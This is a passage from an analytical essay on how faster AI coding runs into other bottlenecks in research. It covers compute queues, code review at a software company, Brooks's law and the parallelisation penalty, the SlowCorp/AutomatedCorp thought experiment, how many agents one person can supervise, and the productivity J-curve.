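Here ρ (rho) is the reviewer's utilisation and τ (tau) is the average time a review takes. $c_a$ measures how irregular the arrivals are, and equals the standard deviation of the gaps between them divided by the average gap. $c_s$ is the same ratio for review times. Both are 0 if arrivals are evenly spaced and every review takes the same time, and both are 1 in the random model above.

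| Pattern | Wait at 50% utilisation | Wait at 90% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly regular ($c_a = c_s = 0.5$) | 0.03 days | 0.23 days |
| Random ($c_a = c_s = 1$) | 0.1 days | 0.9 days |
| Arrivals in bursts ($c_a = 3$, $c_s = 1$) | 0.5 days | 4.5 days |

The last row shows roughly what happens if changes arrive nine at a time, as they would if engineers ran nine agents overnight and submitted all the results in the morning.

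*How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) analyses two weeks of records from Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. Bursts of jobs accounted for most of the long waits, and waits tended to be shorter when the machine was less full.

### Why clusters run nearly full

A company could keep its queues short by leaving some chips idle, but chips are expensive. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) puts the price of one Nvidia Blackwell chip at $30,000 to $40,000. A company that owned 1,000 of them and left half idle would have about $17.5 million of unused hardware. Researchers can work on something else while they wait for a run, so it makes sense to keep the cluster busy and accept some delay.

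That delay rises steeply near full capacity. We can model the team's share of the cluster as a simple queue that can finish 6 experiments a week. Before AI, 5 arrived each week, and each spent $1/(6-5) = 1$ week waiting and running, on average. If faster coding raises arrivals to 5.7 a week, throughput goes up by 14%, but the average time per experiment rises to 3.3 weeks. With random arrivals, the team could approach the full gain of 20% only by accepting ever longer waits.

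Queueing delays are shorter on large clusters than on small ones because many jobs share the same pool of chips. Likewise, if ten reviewers share one queue and each is busy 90% of the time, a change waits only 0.07 days on average, because one of them usually becomes free soon. With a single reviewer who is just as busy, the average wait is 0.9 days. A big training run benefits less from sharing because it needs hundreds or thousands of chips to be free at once.

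Over ten days in autumn 2024, Sheinberg and colleagues monitored 7,399 jobs on 319 chips in a cluster at Princeton University. The median wait was nearly 2 hours for jobs that needed one chip and 2 days for jobs that needed several. Yet the chips' processing units were only 29% busy overall.

Long queues and idle processors can occur together because a job reserves a whole chip even if it hardly uses it. The queue depends on the share of time that chips are reserved. Half of the Princeton jobs kept the processing units less than 5% busy on average. Only about a fifth of users' estimates of how long their jobs would run came within a factor of two of the actual time, which made it harder to schedule the jobs efficiently.

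Fixed quotas also waste capacity. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a university cluster whose 219 chips are divided among twelve groups by monthly quota. Bursts of daytime jobs used up a group's quota, so further jobs queued, and the chips then stood idle until the group's next busy period. Over a week, average compute utilisation was 19.8%.

These clusters are a doubtful guide to a leading AI company. Chemists and chemical engineers reserved about 61% of the chip time at Princeton, and computer scientists only 5%. Evidence from machine learning clusters is older or less detailed:

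- In *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019), waits were mostly short. In one part of the cluster, 25% of jobs that needed more than four chips waited at least ten minutes, compared with 10% of one-chip jobs.
- *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) reports that most users had no serious delays, while a few had jobs stuck for a long time.
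- *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers a cluster on which people built language models. Unlike in earlier records, larger jobs did not wait longer. Companies may reserve chips in advance for their big training runs and leave everyone else to queue for the rest.

The average wait can therefore be short even when the queue slows down the most important experiments. Most people may get their chips quickly while the few who test ideas at large scale wait for days, and a survey of typical users might not reveal the problem. No leading laboratory seems to publish its queue times, so we don't know how much of a research project is spent waiting for chips.

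### The theory of constraints

The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt turned this kind of reasoning into a five-step procedure, the *theory of constraints*, which he popularised in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. A constraint is a bottleneck. Here are the steps applied to the team whose engineers can now code 25 experiments a week, while its cluster can run only 6 and its reviewers can check only 8.

1. Find the constraint. Work piles up in front of it, and the stages after it run out of things to do. Here, finished programs wait for the cluster while reviewers have time to spare.
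2. Use the constraint fully. Suppose one run in six is worthless because of a bug. The engineers now have time to try each program on a single chip first. If this catches every such bug, the team gets 6 useful runs a week instead of 5.
3. Pace everything else to the constraint. If the engineers coded 25 experiments a week, the backlog would grow by 19 each week. After four weeks it would hold 76 experiments, or more than twelve weeks of work for the cluster, and later results would have made many of them pointless. They could instead keep three experiments ready and code another whenever the cluster takes one. By Little's law, each would wait about half a week.
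4. Enlarge the constraint. If the company doubles the team's chips, the cluster can run 12 experiments a week. The team finishes only 8, because review is now the slowest stage.
5. Look again. More chips would now be wasted, so the team has to return to the first step and work on review.

The second and third steps increase the gain from AI without any new chips. Before AI, the team did 5 runs a week, but one in six was worthless, so it got about 4.2 useful runs. With the extra checks, it gets 6 useful runs, so the multiplier is 1.44 instead of 1.2. Pacing also removes most of the problem with random arrivals. Engineers who can write a program in hours can always have one ready, which keeps the cluster full without a long queue. The fourth step doesn't count towards the research progress multiplier, which holds chips fixed.

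Records from one language model project suggest that the second step might matter a lot. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster on which a team developed a Japanese medical model between June 2024 and March 2025. Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5% of the chip time used. Much of that time may have been useful, since researchers often stop a run once they have learned enough from it. But if even a quarter of that time went on avoidable mistakes, the team lost about 18% of its chip time.

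Goldratt's procedure suits factories better than laboratories. Products in a factory move in one direction, but an experiment with a strange result goes back to an earlier stage. If half of all experiments need a second run, a cluster that can manage 6 runs a week finishes only 4 experiments. Experiments also differ enormously in value, while a factory's products are worth roughly the same as each other. A team can therefore follow the procedure, keep its chips 100% busy, and still learn little because its experiments are dull.

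### What happened to review when code output doubled

One software company has provided an unusually complete record of what happens when coding speeds up and a later stage doesn't. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before someone adds them to the main version.

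*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The pull requests also got larger, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

AI probably caused only part of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with others at the company in the same month, they estimated that AI use had multiplied output by 1.46. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Conditions at the company also favoured AI, since engineers had no limit on what they could spend on the tools.

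Total pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review on average, and the company changed its review process.

| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
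| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| Someone merged it | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers wrote comments on about $3.1 \times 21/39 = 1.7$ times as many pull requests as before, only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. So each person did about as much careful reviewing as before, and most of the extra code was approved without comments or had no human review. If the company had required comments on the same 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had worked at the same pace, it could have handled only about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, instead of 3.1 times.

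Waiting times changed much as a queueing model would predict. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell because more code was being merged without human review, not because reviewers had become faster.

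It is hard to tell whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They call the merge rate essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. None of these measures would detect code that works today but is hard to maintain next year. Many of the old reviews may have been unnecessary, so that removing the bottleneck did little harm, or the problems may appear later.

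Studies disagree about whether AI-written code gets through review faster or more slowly. He and colleagues found that, at this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same person in the same month. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, and suggests that they may be smaller and more focused. Pull requests can also merge quickly because nobody reviewed them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people and AI had written together closed without an explicit review.

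### From written code to released software

After a change is merged, more steps remain before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far through these steps the gains from AI persist, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and compared how the two groups' output changed.

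Their data cover tools that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside her, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
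| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Both figures are sums of separate estimates for each kind of AI tool, made on different groups of developers, so nobody observed a single group go from using no AI tools to using all of them. The figure for releases also leaves out any contribution from agents working alone, which Demirer and colleagues couldn't isolate.

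They explain the pattern with a model in which each layer of work combines the output of the layer below with human effort. They fitted it to the effects of the line-completion tools, which help only with writing code. The best fit has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one layer and the human effort at the next. If output at one layer grows by a factor $G$ and human effort at the next stays the same, output there grows by

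$$G_{\text{next}} = \left(0.75\,G^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

The line-completion tools raised the amount of code 3.3 times. For that increase, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files, 1.30 times as many commits and, after three more layers, 1.09 times as many releases. The measured effects were 1.51, 1.36 and 1.10. With these numbers, even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by only about 9%. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised releases by 20%, more than that limit. Demirer and colleagues explain this by noting that agents also help with later layers, such as preparing pull requests.

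The fit is suggestive, but the model has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only five measured effects. It also assumes that human effort at the later layers stays constant, although developers could have moved some of the time they saved there.

The 30% increase in releases could understate how much more software reached users, because releases vary in size. A developer who publishes a new version every month might put three times as many improvements into each one without changing the number of releases. The count of lines overstates the increase because AI often writes longer code to do the same thing.

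App store data partly address this objection because they show whether people use the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Either the extra apps are worse, or users' limited attention has become the last bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

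### How far does this carry over to AI research?

Software development and AI research share their early stages, and people have also begun to review less of AI developers' public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the paper's term for what are apparently people who run many agents at once. This group's rate was only about 50% before such agents existed, so the agents don't fully explain why it is low.

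The later stages differ more. He and colleagues' company could get around its reviewers within months because software was able to take over part of their job. A laboratory can't get around its cluster in the same way. For experiments that need a lot of compute, the software evidence therefore probably understates how much of a coding speedup gets lost. (Whether AI can do the reviewing well, or make the chips go further, is a question for a later section.)

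The 30% figure may be too pessimistic for small experiments. Most never become products, so nobody has to package them, write a manual or find users. Much research code is also new, and AI seems to help more with new code. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. But the large shared systems that a laboratory uses for its biggest training runs may be more like the older projects.

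The initial gain may not carry over to AI companies either. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, and by 217% among the least active quarter, who had previously averaged less than one commit every two weeks. Full-time engineers at an AI company presumably resemble the most active quarter.

Weak review also does more harm in research than in app development. Users usually notice and report bugs in an app, but a bug in an experiment can make a useless idea look good, and the team may find out only after it has used the idea in a large run. A company that accepted research code without reading it could run as many experiments as before while learning less from each.

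The software studies are therefore good evidence that gains shrink from one stage to the next, and that people send work around a queue when it is full. They give little basis for estimating how much AI speeds up research, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

### Who decides what gets a large run

After a small experiment shows promise, someone has to decide whether the idea should get the compute for a large run. Like other stages of the work, this decision has its own capacity and queue. Labs publish very little about how they make these decisions, so the numbers below are invented.

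Suppose one research lead approves every run above a certain size. She can assess 10 proposals a week, and 8 arrive. In a simple queueing model, teams wait an average of half a week for an answer. If faster coding raises the number of proposals to 9.5 a week, the average wait rises to 2 weeks. She could let teams start smaller runs without asking her. If that removed four fifths of the proposals, she would receive 1.9 a week and answer each within a day on average, but some chips would go to runs she would have refused.

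The timing of decisions matters even when the decision-makers have time to spare. Suppose a committee meets every two weeks, and each round of a project takes 2 weeks of coding and 1 week of running the code before the committee sees the result. If results are equally likely to be ready at any point between meetings, they wait 1 week on average, so an average round takes 4 weeks. AI that makes coding 5 times faster cuts this to 2.4 weeks. Holding the meeting every week would then save another 0.5 weeks, while eliminating the remaining coding time would save 0.4. Individual projects may gain more or less than the average. For example, a team that is ready on day 3 of the two-week cycle instead of day 10 gets its decision no sooner, because it still waits for the same meeting.

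A company may also have too few large runs to test every candidate idea. Suppose it has enough compute for four a quarter, and faster coding raises the number of candidates from 12 to 60. It still tests only four ideas at large scale, so faster coding helps only if it lets the company choose better ones. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the best four out of 12 are on average about 1.0 standard deviation better than a typical idea, and the best four out of 60 about 1.9. Five times as many candidates therefore give less than twice the advantage, and only if the company can tell which ideas are best. If its evidence from small tests has a correlation of 0.5 with an idea's true value, both figures halve, to about 0.5 and 0.9. If the correlation is zero, the extra 48 candidates add nothing. Research taste and informative small tests therefore matter more when faster coding produces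 more candidates.

An idea that succeeds at large scale may have to wait again, because developers settle most of a model's recipe before its main training run begins. If a company starts such a run every six months, a finished idea waits three months on average for the next one. This delay does less damage than a full queue because a recipe can include many improvements at once. If ideas arrive twice as fast, each model can include twice as many, though each idea is still about three months late. The delay slows the pace of research only when researchers need to see how the finished model behaves before choosing what to try next. They then have to wait for it in every round, however quickly they code.

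## Do more workers help as much as faster ones?

The formula for labour and compute treated research labour as a single quantity, so ten times as many workers counted the same as workers ten times as fast. AI can provide both, since a company can run agents that work faster than people and run thousands of copies at once. But software managers learned long ago that adding people helps much less than making them faster, and sometimes doesn't help at all.

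### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. It took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, and more than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he stated what he called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." His summary of the book twenty years later, *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month* (1995), gives three causes:

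- Someone has to divide the work again, which disrupts everyone and wastes some of what they have already done.
- Newcomers need training, usually from people who would otherwise be working on the project.
- More people have to keep each other informed.

In Brooks's example, three people expect to finish a 12 person-month project in four months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate is right, 9 person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two carry on. At the end of that month, 7 person-months of work remain, and five people have one month to do it.

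Brooks concludes that the project finishes just as late as if nobody had joined, but training alone doesn't explain this. The original three would have finished at the end of month 5, whereas five trained people could do the remaining 7 person-months of work by the middle of that month. Adding the newcomers saves no time only if dividing the work again and testing it for longer takes another 3 person-months. This seems plausible when the parts of a program depend heavily on each other and unlikely when they don't. Brooks admitted that the law was an outrageous oversimplification.

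Of the things that slow down a larger team, communication grows fastest. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, $n$ people form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 10 pairs for 5 people and 1,225 for 50. Suppose each person spends half an hour a week on each colleague. In a team of 5, that takes 2 hours of each person's 40-hour week and leaves the team 190 hours in total for other work. In a team of 50, it takes 24.5 hours each and leaves 775 hours, so ten times as many people do only about 4 times as much work. Beyond 41 people, each new member takes up more of the team's time than they add.

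### When extra people don't get in each other's way

A hierarchy avoids most of these conversations. If the 50 people form ten teams of five and only the team leads talk to other teams, there are 100 pairs within teams and 45 between leads, for a total of 145 instead of 1,225. But this works only if people rarely need the details of what other teams are doing.

Modular design makes that possible. Programmers split the software into parts that interact only through agreed interfaces, so each team can change its own part freely. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers shouldn't even see the inside of other people's modules. Brooks called this a recipe for disaster in 1975, because it relies on everyone defining the interfaces perfectly, but by 1995 he agreed with Parnas. Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, argues that Brooks's law only describes bad project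 management, in which someone adds people without reorganising the work, though he accepts that thirty programmers can't do in a day what one does in a month.

Data from real projects suggest that interaction makes programmers less productive. Brooks reports figures from Joel Aron of IBM, who studied nine large systems. Programmers produced about 10,000 instructions a year where people and program parts interacted very little, 5,000 where they interacted somewhat, and 1,500 where they interacted a lot. The last group was presumably also harder to write. QSM's *Software Estimation Best Practices* reports that very large teams cost about 3 times the average for a program of 50,000 lines and almost 8 times for one of a million lines. These projects suffered more from higher costs and defects than from delays. But QSM, which sells estimation tools, suspects that some of them were already in trouble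 when managers added people.

Small teams of excellent people lose less time to coordination but may be too slow. Brooks imagined ten programmers who were seven times as productive as ordinary ones, and seven times more productive again because they had fewer people to talk to. They would still have needed about 10 years to write OS/360. To finish in four years, each of the ten would have had to do the work of 125 people. IBM couldn't hire people like that, so it had to accept the inefficiency of coordinating a thousand. A company with fast enough AI might be able to use a small team instead.

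### The parallelisation penalty

Models of research often combine all these drawbacks into one number, λ (unrelated to the arrival rate in the last section), which usually lies between 0 and 1. If a company has $N$ times as many workers, its research effort is $N^{\lambda}$ times as large, whereas if the same workers become $N$ times as fast, it is $N$ times as large. The gap between $N^{\lambda}$ and $N$ is the *parallelisation penalty*.

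| Change | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort from 2× the workers | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2× |
| Effort from 5× the workers | 1.6× | 1.9× | 3.1× | 5× |
| Effort from 50× the workers | 3.2× | 4.8× | 15× | 50× |
| Workers needed to match doubled speed | 10× | 5.7× | 2.7× | 2× |

At λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many workers helps only as much as making the original workers 4.8 times faster. The imaginary team in the first section, whose parallel and serial labour accelerations were 2 and 1.5, had a λ of about 0.6.

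There is little evidence for any particular value. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has used 0.4, which he described as around the harshest penalty he had heard of. He believed it came from software engineering studies but didn't name them. In the thought experiment below, he and Eli Lifland in effect assume 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 workers and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. They chose these values to allow generously for coordination problems, not from measurements.

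Older data on program size offer a rough check. *The Mythical Man-Month* cites two studies in which effort grew with roughly the 1.5th power of a program's length. Doubling the effort then yields $2^{1/1.5} = 1.59$ times as much code, as if λ were 0.67. Brooks later noted that Barry Boehm's data gave powers between 1.05 and 1.2, which correspond to a λ between 0.83 and 0.95. These figures may overstate the penalty, because longer programs are harder to write even for one person. They may also understate it, because bigger projects usually take longer, and the penalty should be worse when a company does the extra work in the same time.

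No single λ fits every team size. In the example with half an hour per colleague, growing from 5 people to 50 gives a λ of about 0.6, but growing beyond 41 makes output fall, which would require a negative λ. A lower value therefore makes sense for the jump to 200,000 workers, though nobody has managed a research team anywhere near that size.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) ask how much faster progress would be if AI could do all the research. Intuitions about a company where AI does all the research are unreliable, so they start with a company whose researchers are slower than today's. They compare three imaginary companies and count each one's chips in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

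| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Talent | All like the median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

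NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers that work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. That speed already includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock. SlowCorp's staff work at one-fiftieth the speed of NormalCorp's. Companies with more working time have fewer chips, so all three have the same total compute.

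Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp raises speed by the same factor as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, raises staff by a factor ten times larger, and also improves the talent. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly any faster, has to explain why labour would matter so much less above today's level than below it.

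### Is the speedup as large as the slowdown?

The production function from the section on compute shows when this argument works. With Greenblatt and Lifland's penalties, SlowCorp has $1/(50 \times 5^{0.7}) = 1/154$ of NormalCorp's labour, and AutomatedCorp has $50 \times 50^{0.3} = 162$ times as much, leaving talent aside. With the same compute and a weight of 0.55 on labour, the results are:

| σ | SlowCorp compared with NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp compared with NormalCorp |
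|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times slower | 16 times faster |
| 0.5 | 85 times slower | 2.2 times faster |

At σ = 1 the two steps are symmetric, and the answer is close to Greenblatt's guess. At σ = 0.5 they aren't, because NormalCorp already has most of the labour its chips can use. We can't tell which value is right by imagining SlowCorp, since it does badly in both cases.

Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this objection with a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research is at a similar point, where having much less of an input would do great harm but having much more would help little. The compute available to researchers has grown more than 10-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and both labour and compute have remained useful throughout.

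A commenter replied that the scarce input might be nearly full-size experiments, whose number hadn't grown as much. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ differ for the same reason. The commenter doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, could have led to today's reasoning models. Greenblatt suggested in reply that AutomatedCorp could build smaller models. If it cut the compute for its largest run to about a thousandth, it would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, it could make up four years in about ten weeks, provided that it could still learn what it needed from experiments at the smaller scale.

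Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and that today's methods weren't designed for that ratio. A company that had always worked this way would have automated more of its experiments and split its training runs across more chips. SlowCorp is therefore slowed by unsuitable methods as well as by a lack of labour. AutomatedCorp gains from having more labour, but it gets no matching gain from its methods. The slowdown we imagine for SlowCorp therefore probably overstates the speedup to expect for AutomatedCorp, though nobody knows by how much.

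Work that has to happen in sequence also complicates the comparison. SlowCorp couldn't complete an ordinary large training run in a week, however many chips it had. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore this because they want to compare only the labour, but one commenter found that impossible. Another agreed with the general argument but thought a speedup of 10 more likely than 20, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times faster. Even at λ = 0.4, the speed and the extra workers together amount to $50 \times 4.8 \approx 239$ times NormalCorp's labour, and most of that comes from the speed.

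Greenblatt and Lifland defend symmetry by imagining aliens who are 50 times slower than us at AI research but have similar computers. To them, a company like NormalCorp would look the way AutomatedCorp looks to us. They would be wrong to argue that faster workers would hardly help, so we need a specific reason to think that returns to labour run out just above the human level. The argument is a good reply to a general suspicion of large speedups. But evidence about σ would be such a reason, and so far it is mixed.

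### Teams of AI agents

Adding agents avoids some of the problems that Brooks described. A new copy can read the project's instructions and code in minutes, and no experienced colleague has to stop work to train it. Projects absorb new people far more slowly. Brooks's book cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of about 30% a year. At that rate, a staff would take about 15 years to grow 50-fold, whereas a company with enough chips could start 50 times as many agents in an afternoon.

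But copies of one model are more likely than people to have the same ideas. Suppose a problem has 20 equally obvious solutions and each of 20 agents picks one at random without consulting the others. On average, they find only about 13 different solutions. One agent that worked 20 times as fast could remember what it had tried and find all 20 in the same time. The 20 agents could also share a list of what they have tried, but each would have to read it, and it grows with the size of the team. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp has solved the problem of copies having the same ideas.

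Agents that change the same code also get in each other's way. If each pair of agents has a 1% chance per day of making incompatible changes, a team of 5 has a conflict about once every ten days, while a team of 50 has about 12 a day. Because conflicts grow with the number of pairs, teams of agents need code that is split into modules, as teams of people do.

Experiments suggest that a group of agents often isn't much better than a single agent that does as much thinking. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams equal budgets of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces as it thinks, to answer questions that required combining several facts. Across three families of models, the single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela argue that passing information between agents can't add to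 it, because one agent's summary contains no more information about the problem than that agent's full notes. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent has trouble using all the information it is given, as it might on a very long project.

The result also depends on how the single agent uses its budget. *PACE* (2026) re-analyses earlier comparisons, including results from Jwalapuram and colleagues in which teams beat one agent's single answer in 42% of cases. When the single agent answered several times and took the most common answer, teams won 25% of the time and scored 4.1 percentage points lower on average. Both comparisons somewhat favour the single agent, because they use its best score across several entries. In another comparison, with similar compute, two kinds of team beat repeated answering by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

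These tests provide little evidence about λ in research, because their questions are short, with little work to divide among agents, and they measure accuracy rather than elapsed time. Ten agents could finish ten independent experiments much sooner than one agent could, even if the total number of tokens were the same. But the tests do suggest that a team of agents may do better because it does more thinking, which one agent could also do with enough time or speed.

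A company with a fixed number of chips can therefore gain a lot by running fewer, faster agents. In the thought experiment, AutomatedCorp runs its AI researchers on a fifth of its chips, enough for either 10 million agents at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times human speed. Both groups do the same amount of thinking, but at λ = 0.4 the slow agents are worth $2{,}500^{0.4} = 23$ times NormalCorp's labour, and the fast ones are worth 239 times. Running a model faster usually uses chips less efficiently. But even if the fast agents needed twice as many chips for the same thinking, so that only 100,000 could run, they would be worth 181 times NormalCorp's labour.

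### How many agents can one person direct?

Until AI can do all the research, people also limit how many agents are useful. One person can direct more agents if each can work longer before someone has to check it. Liang points out that an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. In his model, a person checks each agent often enough that it has at least about an 80% chance of making no mistakes between checks.

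Suppose each step takes an agent one minute, each check takes a person five minutes, and the agent waits during the check. The table shows how many agents one person could keep busy. The last column assumes the person also needs time to read the output, equal to a tenth of the agent's working time.

| Steps the agent gets right | Steps between checks | Agents per person, 5-minute checks | Agents per person, with reading time |
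|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 45 | 9 |

If checking an agent's work takes the same time no matter how much it has done, the number of agents one person can direct grows rapidly as the agents improve. If the person has to read a fixed share of the output, that number can never exceed 11 in this example, however reliable the agents become. Real numbers would be lower, because several agents often need attention at once and some have to wait.

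People can direct more agents by checking less, as the "fleet operators" in the last section apparently do. Because their review rates are low, we can't tell how many agents they could direct while still checking the work properly.

Better agents may also reduce the number of people worth having on a project. Liang predicts this because each person's agents produce more work for everyone else to keep up with. But the best team size would shrink even if each person required no more coordination than before. Suppose a project needs 840 days of human effort, which people can share equally, and each person adds one day of coordination to the schedule. The project finishes soonest with 29 people, after about 58 days. If better agents cut the human effort to 360 days, the best team has 19 people and finishes after about 38 days. The human effort falls by a factor of 2.3, but the project finishes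 only 1.5 times as fast.

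## Why might the gains come late, or look like losses at first?

The calculations so far compare a team that works with AI to the same team without it. They leave out the transition months, when people learn the tools, divide the work differently, and build the tests and instructions that agents need. Measurements taken during those months may show no speedup, or even a slowdown.

### The productivity J-curve

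Economists met this puzzle with computers. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this can happen with any *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. The explanation could apply, for example, to a company that wants to use machine learning and sell its goods online.

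1. It buys computers, which its accounts record as an investment. Its staff also write software, retrain colleagues and teach customers to order online. The accounts record the cost of this work but not the value of what it creates.
2. While staff do this, they produce fewer goods. Measured productivity (output relative to labour and capital) falls, although the company is building something valuable.
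3. Once the new processes work, the same staff and computers produce more. The accounts still leave the processes out of the company's inputs, so measured productivity now overstates the improvement.
4. Eventually the company invests only enough to keep its processes growing in line with everything else, and the error in measured growth disappears.

On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, a little like the letter J. For productivity growth, the size of the error is

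$$\text{true growth} - \text{measured growth} = u\,x\,(g_I - g_K)$$

where $u$ is the uncounted investment that goes with each counted dollar, $x$ is counted investment as a share of output, and $g_I$ and $g_K$ are the growth rates of investment and of the stock of capital. Suppose each dollar spent on computers requires 2 uncounted dollars of training and redesign, and computers take 3% of output. If investment grows by 30% a year and the stock by 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 1.2 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 5% and nothing else changes, they overstate it by 0.3 points.

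Nobody records $u$, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets that the accounts leave out. In the 2021 published version of their paper, they estimated that counting the hidden investment in computers and software would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. But a high share price can also reflect market power or excessive optimism, so the true adjustment could be much smaller.

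A research team's initial dip in output would be partly real. If engineers spend a month building tests for agents, the company runs fewer experiments that month, regardless of how it accounts for their time. But that month's output would be a poor measure of the tools' lasting effect.

### Electric motors

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared the slow payoff from computers with that from electricity. In 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery, according to David's figures as cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

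Before electricity, a large steam engine or waterwheel turned shafts and belts that ran through the whole factory, and each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that early electric factories kept much of this arrangement. Under "group drive", a motor turned a section of shafting that powered several machines. Owners often just added motors to their existing equipment.

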